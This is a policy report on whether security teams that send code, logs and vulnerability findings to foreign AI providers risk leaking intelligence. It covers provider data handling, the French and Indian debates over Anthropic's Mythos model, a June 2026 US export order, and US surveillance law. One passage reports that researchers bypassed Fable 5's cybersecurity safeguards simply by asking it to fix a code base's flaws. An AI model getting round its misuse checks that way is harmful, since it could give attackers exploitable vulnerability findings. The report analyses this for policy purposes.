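# Sending Security Data to Foreign AI Providers: Does It Leak Strategic Intelligence?

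## What security work sends to an AI provider, and what would count as a leak

Governments, banks and armies depend on software, and all large software contains mistakes that an attacker can use. Security teams look for those mistakes, sort through alerts and investigate break-ins. They increasingly do this with large language models, AI systems that read and write text and code. A team usually sends text (the prompt) over the internet to the company that runs the model (the model provider) and receives text back (the output).

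In security work, the prompts describe an institution's defences, and the outputs describe the flaws in them. A flaw is unpatched if nobody has installed a fix for it. It is a zero-day if the software's maker does not know about it or has not yet fixed it. Spies and criminals prize zero-days because the defender has no patch to install. When the AI provider is foreign, the intelligence question is whether another state can end up with a usable list of these flaws because of where the AI work took place.

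Governments already use AI for security work. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly hackathons in which British teams used frontier models, the most capable available, to scan public code repositories from across government. They produced 407 findings, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*. Some of the flaws could have let an attacker skip a login or run code on a government server, and departments fixed all the critical ones. New Zealand's NCSC, in *Frontier AI*, advises organisations that scan their code this way to limit what the AI can reach, so that they do not leak information by accident.

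### What a security team hands over

The most obvious thing customers send is source code. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sells a code-scanning service called Claude Security. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, a customer can connect up to eight repositories, where developers store a program's code and edit history, to a single project. For code hosted outside GitHub, the customer also enters an access token, so Anthropic receives both the code and a credential that gives access to it.

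The customer can then add what the code does not show: architecture documents, how the system is deployed, who can reach it, and which risks the organisation has accepted. In effect, these are the configuration files and network maps, with explanations. OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a similar product, which builds a "threat model" of each program. The model lists the points where an attacker could get in, the places where the program handles sensitive data, and the boundaries between what is trusted and what is not.

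Teams that monitor live systems send logs, alerts and incident reports. Microsoft offers AI agents that sort phishing reports, warnings about data leaving the organisation, and alerts about insiders. An insider alert can name an employee under suspicion, and a foreign intelligence service might value that name more than a software bug.

Here, an agent is a model that works in a loop. It reads a file, runs a command, looks at the result and decides what to do next. Each result goes back to the model in a new prompt, so the transcript accumulates file contents, server names, error messages and sometimes a password that nobody meant to send. For agents that Anthropic hosts, its *API and data retention* states that these transcripts persist until the customer deletes them.

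### Why the output can be more sensitive than the input

Someone who steals source code still has to find the flaws in it. A Claude Security finding gives the file and line, a severity rating, an explanation of how an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw, and whether it is still open. Anthropic rates a flaw "critical" only if anyone can exploit it over the network to both read and change data, without a login or help from a victim. Sorting the findings by severity would show an attacker which flaws to target first. OpenAI's scanner also tries to reproduce each flaw in an isolated environment. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* says this can produce working proofs-of-concept when the environment is tailored to the project. These are small programs or requests that trigger the flaw, so an attacker who has one can skip most of the testing.

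Claude Security lets users dismiss a finding as an "accepted risk", with a note explaining why, and keeps it closed when later scans report it again. An outsider who read those entries would have a list of real weaknesses that the owner does not plan to fix.

The case for ranking output above input weakens as models improve, because a state with a good model of its own can scan stolen code for flaws, paying only for the computing. Anthropic acknowledges that two scans of the same code can return different results, so a rival's scan might also find flaws that the owner's scan missed. Although the finished list of flaws is more dangerous in the short term, the code may well be more dangerous over several years.

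Whichever provider runs the model receives the code and returns the findings, even if the customer stores the report locally. Anthropic also offers its scanner as a plugin that writes the report to the customer's own disk, and warns that publishing results in a public repository can disclose a live vulnerability.

### The path of one request

Suppose an analyst asks a model to check one file of login code. The analyst's software combines the file and the instruction into a prompt and encrypts it for transmission. This encryption protects the prompt only from eavesdroppers on the network, because the machine authorized to receive it decrypts it into plain text. Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues (2026), in *DICOMPUTE*, separate secrecy in transit from secrecy during computation for this reason. The first machine to decrypt the prompt may belong to a contractor. For example, OpenAI uses the network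 company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its American and European regional addresses, inside the chosen region.

The next company in the chain may be a cloud reseller, which can change who holds the data. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, Amazon keeps the prompts and outputs of the newest Claude models and does not pass them to Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its Foundry service and gives OpenAI no access to what customers send, but when a customer buys Claude through Foundry, Anthropic processes the data. These arrangements can change within months. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* described a compulsory setting that sent customers' prompts and outputs to Anthropic. AWS now labels that setting "legacy" and shares nothing under it, so a ministry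 relying on a check from June would be wrong about which company holds its data.

The prompt then reaches the processors that run the model. The prompt and the answer being generated sit in the processors' memory in readable form while the model runs. Ordinarily no person looks at them, but someone with full control of the machine could read them unless the provider uses protected hardware designed to shut the operator out. Providers also cache the intermediate numbers the model computes from a prompt, to avoid repeating the work. Anthropic holds these numbers in memory and deletes them when the cache expires. OpenAI may store them, encrypted, on the same machine for up to 24 hours.

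Automated misuse checks also process the text. Microsoft's filters screen prompts and outputs as they pass. Anthropic also looks across many requests, because some attacks show up only as a pattern. Security work is hard to distinguish from misuse, since searching for a flaw looks much like preparing to exploit one. Anthropic tells users of its scanning plugin to expect the cybersecurity filters on its Fable models to flag some requests. It does not say there whether a flag also triggers longer storage or human review, but a team that regularly scans code should expect more flags than one that summarises contracts.

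Security data can also end up in the provider's logs. OpenAI's misuse logs can contain prompts, responses and the results of its automated classifiers. The retention period, which is how long a provider keeps prompts and responses after answering, is commonly thirty days. Some customers have a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, under which the provider keeps neither once it has processed the request. Even then, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it can keep content to comply with the law or combat misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a newer scheme in which the logs can be stored in the customer's own cloud account while Anthropic's software continues to analyse them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) catalogues the billing and routing records that providers also keep, which show who made the request, how much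 text went each way, and which region handled it.

Human reviewers may read some of the conversations a provider retains. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no Anthropic employee can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. On Bedrock, Amazon employees may review flagged Claude traffic, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Microsoft's reviewers need a manager's approval for temporary access, and for models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers work inside that area.

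Anthropic deletes ordinary traffic on a set schedule, but it may keep flagged material for up to two years, and a legal obligation can also override the schedule. A hosted list of findings is kept on a different schedule because the service needs a record of each flaw to track its repair. Claude Security does not support ZDR or customer-managed keys, which are encryption keys that the customer holds and without which nobody can read the stored data.

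### Where the data sits, and whose law reaches it

Several of these steps involve data residency, which is a promise to store or process data in a named country or region. Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over a company, wherever that company's servers are. A ministry can obtain residency in its own capital and still depend on a provider that is subject to foreign courts. Singh and Sengupta (2025) note in *Sovereign AI* that localisation laws, which require data to stay in the country, do not by themselves prevent foreign entities from accessing or managing it.

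Data residency may also cover storage but not processing. OpenAI offers regional storage in India, Japan and Australia but no regional processing there, so it may process an Indian customer's prompt in another country. Microsoft's "Global" deployments store data in the geography the customer chose but may process it anywhere the model runs. Ansari notes that a provider's routing records show where it admitted and routed a request, but not which physical machine processed it.

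### Four conditions for a leak

Strategic intelligence leakage means that a foreign state gains usable knowledge of another state's weaknesses through a model provider. It takes four things together:

1. The provider holds the data in readable form.
2. A foreign state can get it by law, by consent or by theft. The legal route is compelled access, a government's power to make a company hand over data. Consent covers a company that shares willingly.
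3. That state could not easily learn the same thing in some other way.
4. The knowledge arrives before the owner has fixed the flaw.

The risk of legal demands comes mainly from the provider's home government, but any state with capable hackers could steal the data, including one that the home government regards as an enemy. The deadline in the last condition suits flaws better than network maps. A patch can fix a flaw in an afternoon, but the layout of a ministry's systems may stay the same for years, and knowledge of it stays useful until somebody rebuilds them.

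An invented example shows how much each condition matters. A ministry has a foreign provider's model scan two million lines of secret code. The model finds 40 flaws, and the ministry needs 90 days to fix them all, at a rate of one every 2.25 days. The provider stores the findings in readable form. On day 10, when four flaws have been fixed and 36 remain open, a foreign intelligence service obtains the list. If each day that one flaw stays open counts as a "flaw-day", the service has about 1,460 flaw-days to exploit.

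If the service gets the list on day 60 instead, it finds 14 open flaws and about 215 flaw-days, roughly a seventh as many as in the earlier case. The list is less useful still if the engineers repaired the worst flaws first, and after day 90 it is only of historical interest. Early deletion by the provider gives only limited protection, because the theft can happen before it. If the provider erases everything on day 30 and the theft happens on day 29, the thief still gets 28 open flaws and up to 61 days in which to use them.

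If the ministry runs the model on its own machines, the provider has no findings to give up, although a thief can still attack the ministry directly. If the provider runs the model but keeps only billing records, those records would show about 20 million tokens for the two million lines, assuming perhaps ten tokens (words or fragments of words) a line. A foreign intelligence service reading them would learn that the ministry had processed something large that week, but very little about how to break in.

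Switching to a domestic provider removes a foreign government's simplest legal route to the data. The data can still be stolen, and the ministry may be worse off if the domestic firm guards its servers less well than the foreign one did.

Finally, suppose that 30 of the 40 flaws are in open-source components that anyone can download. A state with a capable model could find many of those on its own, so the leak would mostly reveal the other ten flaws and which of the public ones the ministry has not yet patched. The British hackathons were close to this case because the code was already public. A copy of the 407 findings would mainly have saved a foreign service some work, and fixing the flaws quickly mattered more than keeping the list secret.

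Losing access to an AI provider, because the provider or its government cuts a customer off, is a separate risk from a leak. If the invented ministry is cut off on day 20, no foreign state learns anything new about its systems, but the ministry still has 32 open flaws and can no longer use the same tool to check its repairs. Singh and Sengupta count reliance on foreign AI interfaces as a threat to a country's autonomy in its own right. Reducing this risk can increase the risk of a leak. Signing up a second foreign provider protects the ministry against a cut-off, but it also reveals the ministry's flaws to another company, perhaps under another government.

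## France and India: should an American model read sensitive code?

In the spring of 2026, France and India each had to decide whether to let Mythos, an Anthropic model, read sensitive code. Mythos finds and exploits software flaws so well that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, through a programme for defenders called Project Glasswing. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told a parliamentary inquiry in Paris that Mythos must not scan the army's code. Indian officials were asking the US government for access to Mythos, and Indian companies were already fixing their software with another Claude model.

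### What Mensch objected to

Mensch testified under oath on 12 May 2026, before a National Assembly inquiry into France's dependence on foreign technology. According to the official transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), the inquiry's chairman asked whether he had been able to try Mythos and whether it was as powerful as people said. Mensch did not say whether he had tried it. He said that an American competitor was very good at marketing through fear, and that every company's models had been improving at this work for six months. He then called it unthinkable for Mythos to scan the French army's code bases, because dependence in this field is so "irremediable" that France has to find other solutions.

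So his stated objection was to dependence. He did not say that Anthropic would keep the army's code or that an American agency would read it. Earlier in the hearing he had warned that a supplier could cut off an essential service, and that a country that imports its military AI risks a refusal. He also thought this dependence would soon be hard to reverse, because American firms were buying up the European electricity and computing capacity that a European alternative would need.

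Exposure did come up at the hearing, but in a discussion of cloud services in general. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's head of public affairs, said a cloud should count as sovereign only if the data stored in it never falls under American jurisdiction. Mensch agreed that the reach of foreign law was an issue, then discussed where foreign-owned companies reinvest their profits.

In June the deputy Patricia Lemoine made the argument about leakage more directly. In *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*, she asked the government what France would allow Mythos to examine. She wrote that letting a foreign company under American law comb through sensitive infrastructure potentially means entrusting it with the country's vulnerabilities. She also cited Mensch as saying that a model whose supply chain France does not control cannot scan the army's databases. Mensch had spoken of code bases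 and of dependence, but her version makes him sound as if he was warning about spying.

Mensch had a commercial interest in the answer. Mistral was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. Public bodies supplied about 20% of its software revenue, and Mensch asked the deputies to direct more public spending towards European AI. Mistral would also compete with the product he was warning the state against. That same week, The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* reported that the company was building its own cybersecurity model and had discussed it with European banks.

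That does not make him wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence for his other claim, that Mistral's models can find every flaw publicly credited to Mythos. He gave the deputies no test results, and finding a flaw is easier after someone else has announced it. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his main argument. If American, Chinese and French models can all do this work, an army that used Mythos could switch to another model, so its dependence would be far from irremediable. His argument is stronger against relying on American suppliers in general than against a single scan by one model.

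The inquiry largely shared Mensch's broader worry. It adopted its report on 8 July, after 45 hearings, and called France "vassalisée" (reduced to a vassal) by American technology companies, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* (2026). Mensch had ended his testimony with the same image.

### What India did

India's government and its largest software companies made the opposite assumption, that attackers would soon have something like Mythos and that India had to find the flaws first. In late May, ThePrint's *Mythos risk prompts India to test for financial software flaws* (2026) reported, citing unnamed Indian officials, that Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) were testing their own software and that Infosys wanted to develop patches for Finacle, its widely used banking software. Neither company had Mythos, so they were using Claude Opus 4.7 to patch what they found.

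CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, was separately testing the government's login systems and Aadhaar, the national identity system. ThePrint links Opus 4.7 to the companies' work but names no model for the Aadhaar tests, so its report does not establish that an American model read Aadhaar's code.

The companies' tests were sensitive because Infosys runs India's service-tax system, TCS runs its passport system, and financial firms around the world use Infosys's Finacle software. This creates concentration risk, the danger that a breach, order or failure at a single holder exposes many organisations. A leaked list of Finacle flaws could harm banks in countries that had no say in which AI provider Infosys used. The officials said the tests took place in "a secure environment", but that leaves unclear whether Anthropic or a cloud reseller received the code.

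To limit exposure, Indian officials wanted Mythos in a secure setup, preferably inside India, and had picked a facility where they could test it on sensitive data. Anthropic had told them that the US government would decide whether and when any country or company got the model. One official still saw closer cooperation with the United States as key to protecting government networks and as a way to rely less on China.

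The access came in stages. In June, a few undisclosed Indian organisations received an earlier version, Mythos Preview, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). The government was still negotiating in July. That month, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said that existing models could handle 60–70% of the testing, as Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported. Ten days later, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reported that the substitutes offered 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities. Neither figure measures the share of flaws found, but both imply that India thought it was missing something without Mythos.

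By the autumn, CERT-In also had access to the model. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) cites a senior official as saying that the agency was using limited datasets in an isolated environment to reduce the exposure of sensitive information. Using less data limits what a leak could reveal. Isolation protects CERT-In's live systems, but not necessarily the data the agency submits. Anthropic has not publicly described the arrangement.

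### Prakash's case for open models

Some Indians thought the government should not have asked at all. The technology-law analyst Pranesh Prakash (2026) argued in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* that if India's critical infrastructure depends on proprietary American models, its defences "can be revoked by a whim of US foreign policy". The *Indian Express* published his article on 29 April, more than six weeks before the US government did something close to that.

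He preferred open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. He pointed out that Mythos's best-known discoveries of flaws had taken thousands of attempts and a lot of money, and that researchers had reproduced many of them with smaller open models. He also argued that most successful attacks use known flaws that nobody has patched. On that view, a defender gains more from quick repairs and a good model it can afford to run all the time than from occasional use of the best one.

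The obvious objection is that many of the leading open models are Chinese, including Kimi K2.5, one of Prakash's own examples. He accepted that China is a potential threat but said the real choice is between dependency and sovereignty, because India can modify an openly licensed model and run it locally. This is a good answer about access to a model India has already downloaded, since nobody can switch off that copy, but India would still depend on foreign companies to release the next one.

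Prakash's argument, like Mensch's, is about control of the supply. He does not discuss the provider reading India's code.

### The case for using the foreign model anyway

Attackers can exploit any flaw they find before the defender does. If Mensch is right that several countries' models can find the same flaws, attackers can use those models too, and a defender who waits for a domestic product risks letting them find the flaws first.

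European institutions seem to have worried more about going without Mythos than about espionage. The Star reported in May that they had largely been unable to get the model, which added to fears of a transatlantic security gap, while banks were under pressure to fix flaws that AI tools could exploit. OpenAI had meanwhile given its own cybersecurity model to several large European firms, including the Spanish bank BBVA. Brussels negotiated with Anthropic for months. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5 in September, three months after the selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Even Lemoine, who worried about handing over France's weaknesses, said that a tool that finds flaws before attackers do promises real protection. But an institution may want the model and still be unwilling to show it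 everything. ENISA can test Mythos on code that is not secret, but an army that uses it to scan weapons software has to show it secret code.

Suppose the invented ministry with 40 flaws refuses the scan, and outside attackers find just one of the flaws on their own at the start of the year. They have 365 flaw-days to exploit. If the ministry runs the scan instead, it repairs the average flaw after about 45 days, which leaves those attackers 45 flaw-days. But if the scan results leak on day 10, a foreign service gets about 1,460 flaw-days. A one-in-five chance of such a leak adds 292 on average, for a total of 337 with the scan, compared with 365 without it.

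Even with a leak risk that high, scanning results in slightly fewer flaw-days than not scanning. If attackers would have found five flaws unaided, the total is 517 flaw-days with the scan and 1,825 without it. If they would have found none, the scan only adds risk. This calculation assumes every flaw-day is equally harmful, whoever knows about the flaw, which probably understates the damage when a capable foreign military gets the whole list at once.

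The number of flaws outsiders could find unaided therefore matters a great deal, and the two countries' cases differ on this point. ThePrint describes the Indian tests as covering public-facing financial and government software, which attackers can probe every day, but very few outsiders can get at the French army's source code. India could be right to use the foreign model on a login page while France is right to refuse it for a weapons system. France could also scan the code with a domestic model, but Mensch did not provide the test results needed to judge how useful that would be.

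### The order of 12 June 2026

A month after Mensch's testimony, the US government showed that the cut-off he feared could happen. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards against misuse, to the general public. On 12 June, the company received an export-control order covering both.

The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes its terms. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination or to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. He gave no reason for the restriction, though he cited laws on civilian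 technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to prepare. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), is timestamped 10:29 pm, about five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.7, which Infosys and TCS had been working with.

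The US government ordered the recall because Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular code base and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws, and called the recall disproportionate.

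Lawyers doubted that the government had the power to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had said in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the department's export-control chief, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). Foreign users had lost the models within hours, whether or not the order was lawful.

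Washington relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models had stunted US allies' cyber capabilities. This first step did little for those allies. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after nearly three weeks. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over Mythos 5 for its international partners.

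On 26 June OpenAI also released its new model, GPT-5.6, first to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Buying from a second American provider would not have guaranteed a foreign ministry the newest model that week.

### Dependence or leakage?

The June order shows that a state can command a provider and that the provider will obey at once even when it disagrees, but it is not evidence that the American government read any customer's data. Lutnick cited powers over who may receive a technology, and his letter restricted only access to the models. To obtain customers' code, the government would need a different legal power or the company's consent.

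Anthropic's promises after the shutdown bear more directly on consent. The company offered the government earlier access to new models, quick notice of serious misuse patterns, and advance copies of its threat-intelligence reports. It also offered to join a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Misuse reports must draw on what some users typed, but the promises do not include handing over ordinary customers' code or the flaws found in it.

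On the public evidence, Mensch and Prakash have the stronger case when they put dependence first. The June shutdown affected customers with nothing to hide as much as those with secrets. But the comparison is a little unfair, because public records will tend to show more cut-offs than leaks even if leaks are common. Everyone could see the shutdown, whereas an intelligence service that obtained a list of unpatched flaws would try to hide the fact.

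The two dangers also call for different precautions. India's plan to host Mythos on its own soil could limit exposure, but the June order would still have applied, because it covered exports to every destination and transfers within a foreign country. A copy already running in New Delhi might have kept working, but a new version would have needed a licence. An open-weight model on the ministry's own machines protects against both dangers, but it has to be good enough to find the flaws.

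For code scanning, Mensch may have picked the weaker of the two objections. A customer that loses its scanner keeps its saved findings and completed repairs, and can continue with another model. Dependence is much more serious when the customer needs the model every hour, as in the military command centres that Mensch also described to the deputies. With the army's source code, the greater danger is that someone else gets a copy of the findings, because restoring access to the model would not undo the leak.

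## American law: what US agencies can demand from an AI company

The export order of June 2026 restricted only who could use Anthropic's newest models. American agencies need other powers to read what customers send to a model. The FBI and federal prosecutors use warrants to get criminal evidence. Intelligence agencies use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a 1978 law that set up a secret court to approve surveillance. They usually don't need a court's approval to collect outside the United States.

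European critics have mostly criticized the use of criminal investigation powers, because of a 2018 law called the CLOUD Act. An agency that wanted to learn about unpatched flaws in a foreign ministry's systems would more likely use one of the intelligence powers.

### Criminal warrants and the CLOUD Act

American investigators get customer data from technology companies under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The legal scholars Swire and Daskal explain its requirements in a 2019 guide. With a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval in advance, investigators can get basic details such as the subscriber's name. To get other records of how someone used an account, they must give a court "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation. To get content, they need a judge to find probable cause to believe that someone has committed a specific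 crime and that the account holds evidence of it.

Prompts and outputs would almost certainly count as content. *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, a white paper from the international law firm CMS, describes a weaker test for content more than 180 days old. That test is still in the statute, but after a 2010 court ruling the Justice Department adopted a policy of getting a warrant for older content too.

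These warrants cover data that the provider has already stored. Investigators need a wiretap order to capture prompts as they arrive. Swire and Daskal note that American judges cannot issue one for interception outside the United States, so a ministry whose prompts go to a data centre in Frankfurt has some protection against a criminal wiretap.

It has no such protection for stored copies. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland, that warrants under the Stored Communications Act reached only data inside the United States. Congress reversed that with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule. Under the U.S. Code section *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2021), a provider must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether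 it is stored inside or outside the country.

The Justice Department says this only codified earlier law and gave investigators no new authority to acquire data. Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues*, largely agree. They trace the rule to a 1980s drug investigation in which a grand jury ordered the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia to produce records from its branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank replied that foreign secrecy laws forbade it. The court held the bank in contempt, and an appeals court sided with the government after weighing the interests of the countries involved.

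Whether the rule dates from 2018 or the 1980s makes little difference to a French ministry, because either way an American company cannot refuse a warrant on the grounds that the server is in Paris. That is why a Microsoft executive told the French Senate in 2025 that he could not guarantee French data would be kept from US authorities.

### Who has "possession, custody, or control"?

Congress did not define the phrase. Hemmings and colleagues looked at how courts had used it in other kinds of case and found that it mattered whether a company has a legal right to the data and whether it handles the data day to day. Complete legal control or complete day-to-day control is probably enough for the government to demand the data. A company with neither can probably refuse, and the government then has to find whoever has control.

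For AI, the result of this test depends on how the customer buys the model. When a ministry uses one of the newest Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon holds the data, so a warrant served on Amazon should work and one served on Anthropic should produce nothing. The result is less clear under Anthropic's newer scheme, which keeps logs in the customer's own cloud account. The customer owns the logs, but if Anthropic can open them whenever it likes, a court might still decide that Anthropic controls them.

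The government also needs jurisdiction over the company, which is easier to establish than many European buyers may assume. CMS says that US jurisdiction covers European subsidiaries of American companies and European companies that sell to customers in the United States. Swire and Daskal say that it does not cover a company that operates only in Europe. Mistral has an office in California and American customers, so it could plausibly receive an American demand itself. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* argues that foreign customers can still shelter data from exclusive American control by changing who manages the cloud.

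Other countries claim similar powers. In September 2025 an Ontario judge ordered OVHcloud, a French company, to give Canadian police subscriber and account data linked to servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud had argued that its Canadian subsidiary could not access the data and that handing it over would break French law. It has asked a higher court to review the order.

A provider can ask a judge to cancel an American demand on the grounds that the law does not authorise it, complying would be too burdensome, a legal privilege protects the data, or the demand conflicts with another country's law. The CLOUD Act added a procedure for such conflicts, but only for countries that have signed a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022. The EU has none, so a provider defending a French customer would have to rely on comity, the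 judge-made principle that courts should take other countries' laws into account. CMS knew of no cloud provider that had tested this argument in court.

Challenging a demand in court could protect an AI provider's customer even if the provider loses. The hypothetical ministry described earlier needs 90 days to fix its 40 flaws. If its provider spent those 90 days in court and handed over nothing during that time, the ministry would have fixed the flaws before the US government received the list.

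The ministry might not know about any of this. The government does not have to tell a customer about a warrant for their content. The provider may tell the customer unless a court forbids it. A court can do so if notice would put someone in danger, lead a suspect to flee, destroy evidence or intimidate a witness, or otherwise seriously jeopardise the investigation. In 2017 the Justice Department told prosecutors to limit these gag orders to a year except in unusual cases.

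### Why a criminal warrant suits spying badly

A prosecutor should not be able to get a warrant for a list of security weaknesses, because a weakness in a ministry's login page is not evidence that anyone has committed a crime. A warrant must also describe the data it covers, so prosecutors cannot use one to search broadly through the data of a provider's customers. According to CMS, prosecutors who want data held abroad also need approval from the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs. Swire and Daskal say that the CLOUD Act changed only criminal law, and that a different part of the US Code governs requests for intelligence.

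Incident response is an obvious exception. Suppose criminals break into the ministry, and its analysts paste server logs into an American model to work out what happened. Those logs are evidence of a crime, and FBI agents investigating the same gang could plausibly get a warrant for them. Since 2001, federal law has allowed investigators to pass on foreign intelligence that they find in criminal cases. The logs would show how the gang got in, possibly through a weakness that the ministry has not yet fixed.

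The Stored Communications Act also protects foreign customers from other governments. With few exceptions, it bars American providers from giving content to a foreign government that has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. If a ministry in New Delhi uses Claude, Anthropic cannot lawfully hand over the ministry's prompts just because a court in a third country without such an agreement orders it to.

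CMS also points out that the CLOUD Act does not oblige a provider to decrypt data. This protects stored files when only the customer has the key. It helps much less with an AI model, which needs readable text, and Claude Security does not support customer-managed keys.

### Section 702: surveillance without individual orders

Intelligence agencies do not need evidence of a crime to demand a company's help. Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, let them collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes how it worked. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sent the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a certification that set out how agencies would choose targets and handle what they collected. Once the court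 approved it, the agencies picked the targets themselves and directed providers to help.

The agency could target only non-Americans whom it reasonably believed to be outside the United States, and only to gather foreign intelligence. It did not have to show a judge that a particular target was a spy, a terrorist or an official. It designated each target by an identifier such as an email address, so the address that a ministry's analyst uses to log in to an AI service would presumably qualify. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

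Governments were an ordinary subject of this collection. A 2010 certification, which Edward Snowden leaked and the *Washington Post* published in 2014, listed 193 countries that the National Security Agency (NSA) could gather information about. Only Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were exempt.

The power covered stored data as well as new messages. Apple's transparency report lists photos, emails and device backups in its cloud among the data a FISA order can require. A provider could challenge a directive, but only before the secret court, and it could not warn the customer.

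### Does an AI company count as a communications provider?

Agencies could direct only an "electronic communication service provider" to help. Congress did not write that phrase with AI models in mind, so it is unclear whether it covers AI companies. Two of the definition's categories come from the Stored Communications Act, so the same doubt applies to criminal warrants. One category is any service that lets users send or receive electronic communications. The other is a "remote computing service", which offers the public computer storage or processing over a network.

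An AI company could argue that the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover it because customers send messages to it, not through it. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that taking bookings through a website did not make the airline JetBlue an electronic communication service or a remote computing service. Anthropic could add that a remote computing service must be open to the public, and that it gave Mythos only to selected partners.

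But an AI provider, unlike JetBlue, is mainly in the business of processing other people's data over the internet. Federal law also defines an electronic communication as almost any transfer of writing or data over a network, and the definition does not require a human reader.

In April 2024 Congress made the company's argument harder by extending the definition to any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. It exempted hotels, homes, restaurants and community facilities. The secret court had already ruled that one company, reportedly a data-centre operator, fell outside the old wording. The Justice Department promised Congress that it would use the new wording only for companies of that type.

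That promise is the best argument for reading the 2024 change narrowly, but a policy promise binds later officials much less than a statute would. As written, the new definition easily covers a company that stores customers' prompts on its servers, and the old one probably covered most AI providers already.

Even if an AI company successfully argued that the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover it, this might not help the customer much. The Act plainly covers Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose clouds run many of the leading models. In a criminal case, the Act's warrant requirement would also no longer apply to the AI company, so prosecutors could try to get the prompts with an ordinary subpoena.

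### The law lapsed, but collection continues

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, the day Anthropic received its export order, but collection under it did not stop. The secret court had reportedly approved a new one-year authorisation in March, and the law's transition rules keep any "order, authorization, or directive" in force until its own expiry date. The court's order is classified, but the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the same date.

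According to the Congressional Research Service, existing directives still bind the companies, the secret court can still hold a company in contempt, and companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits. This analysis gives little support to the view of some commentators that providers might now refuse to cooperate. In 2008 the same court ruled that directives survived the expiry of an earlier surveillance law with similar transition rules.

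It is less clear whether the government could serve a first directive on an AI company after 12 June. The transition rules preserve directives already issued, which supports the position of a company that had none. But they also preserve the authorisation under which officials issue directives, which the government would rely on.

Congress has not agreed on a replacement. Democratic support for renewal collapsed in the spring, after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a loyalist who worked on mortgages, to run the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. In mid-July, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that lawmakers seemed in no rush. The November midterms revived the question because Democrats won both chambers, and the new Congress is more likely to add limits.

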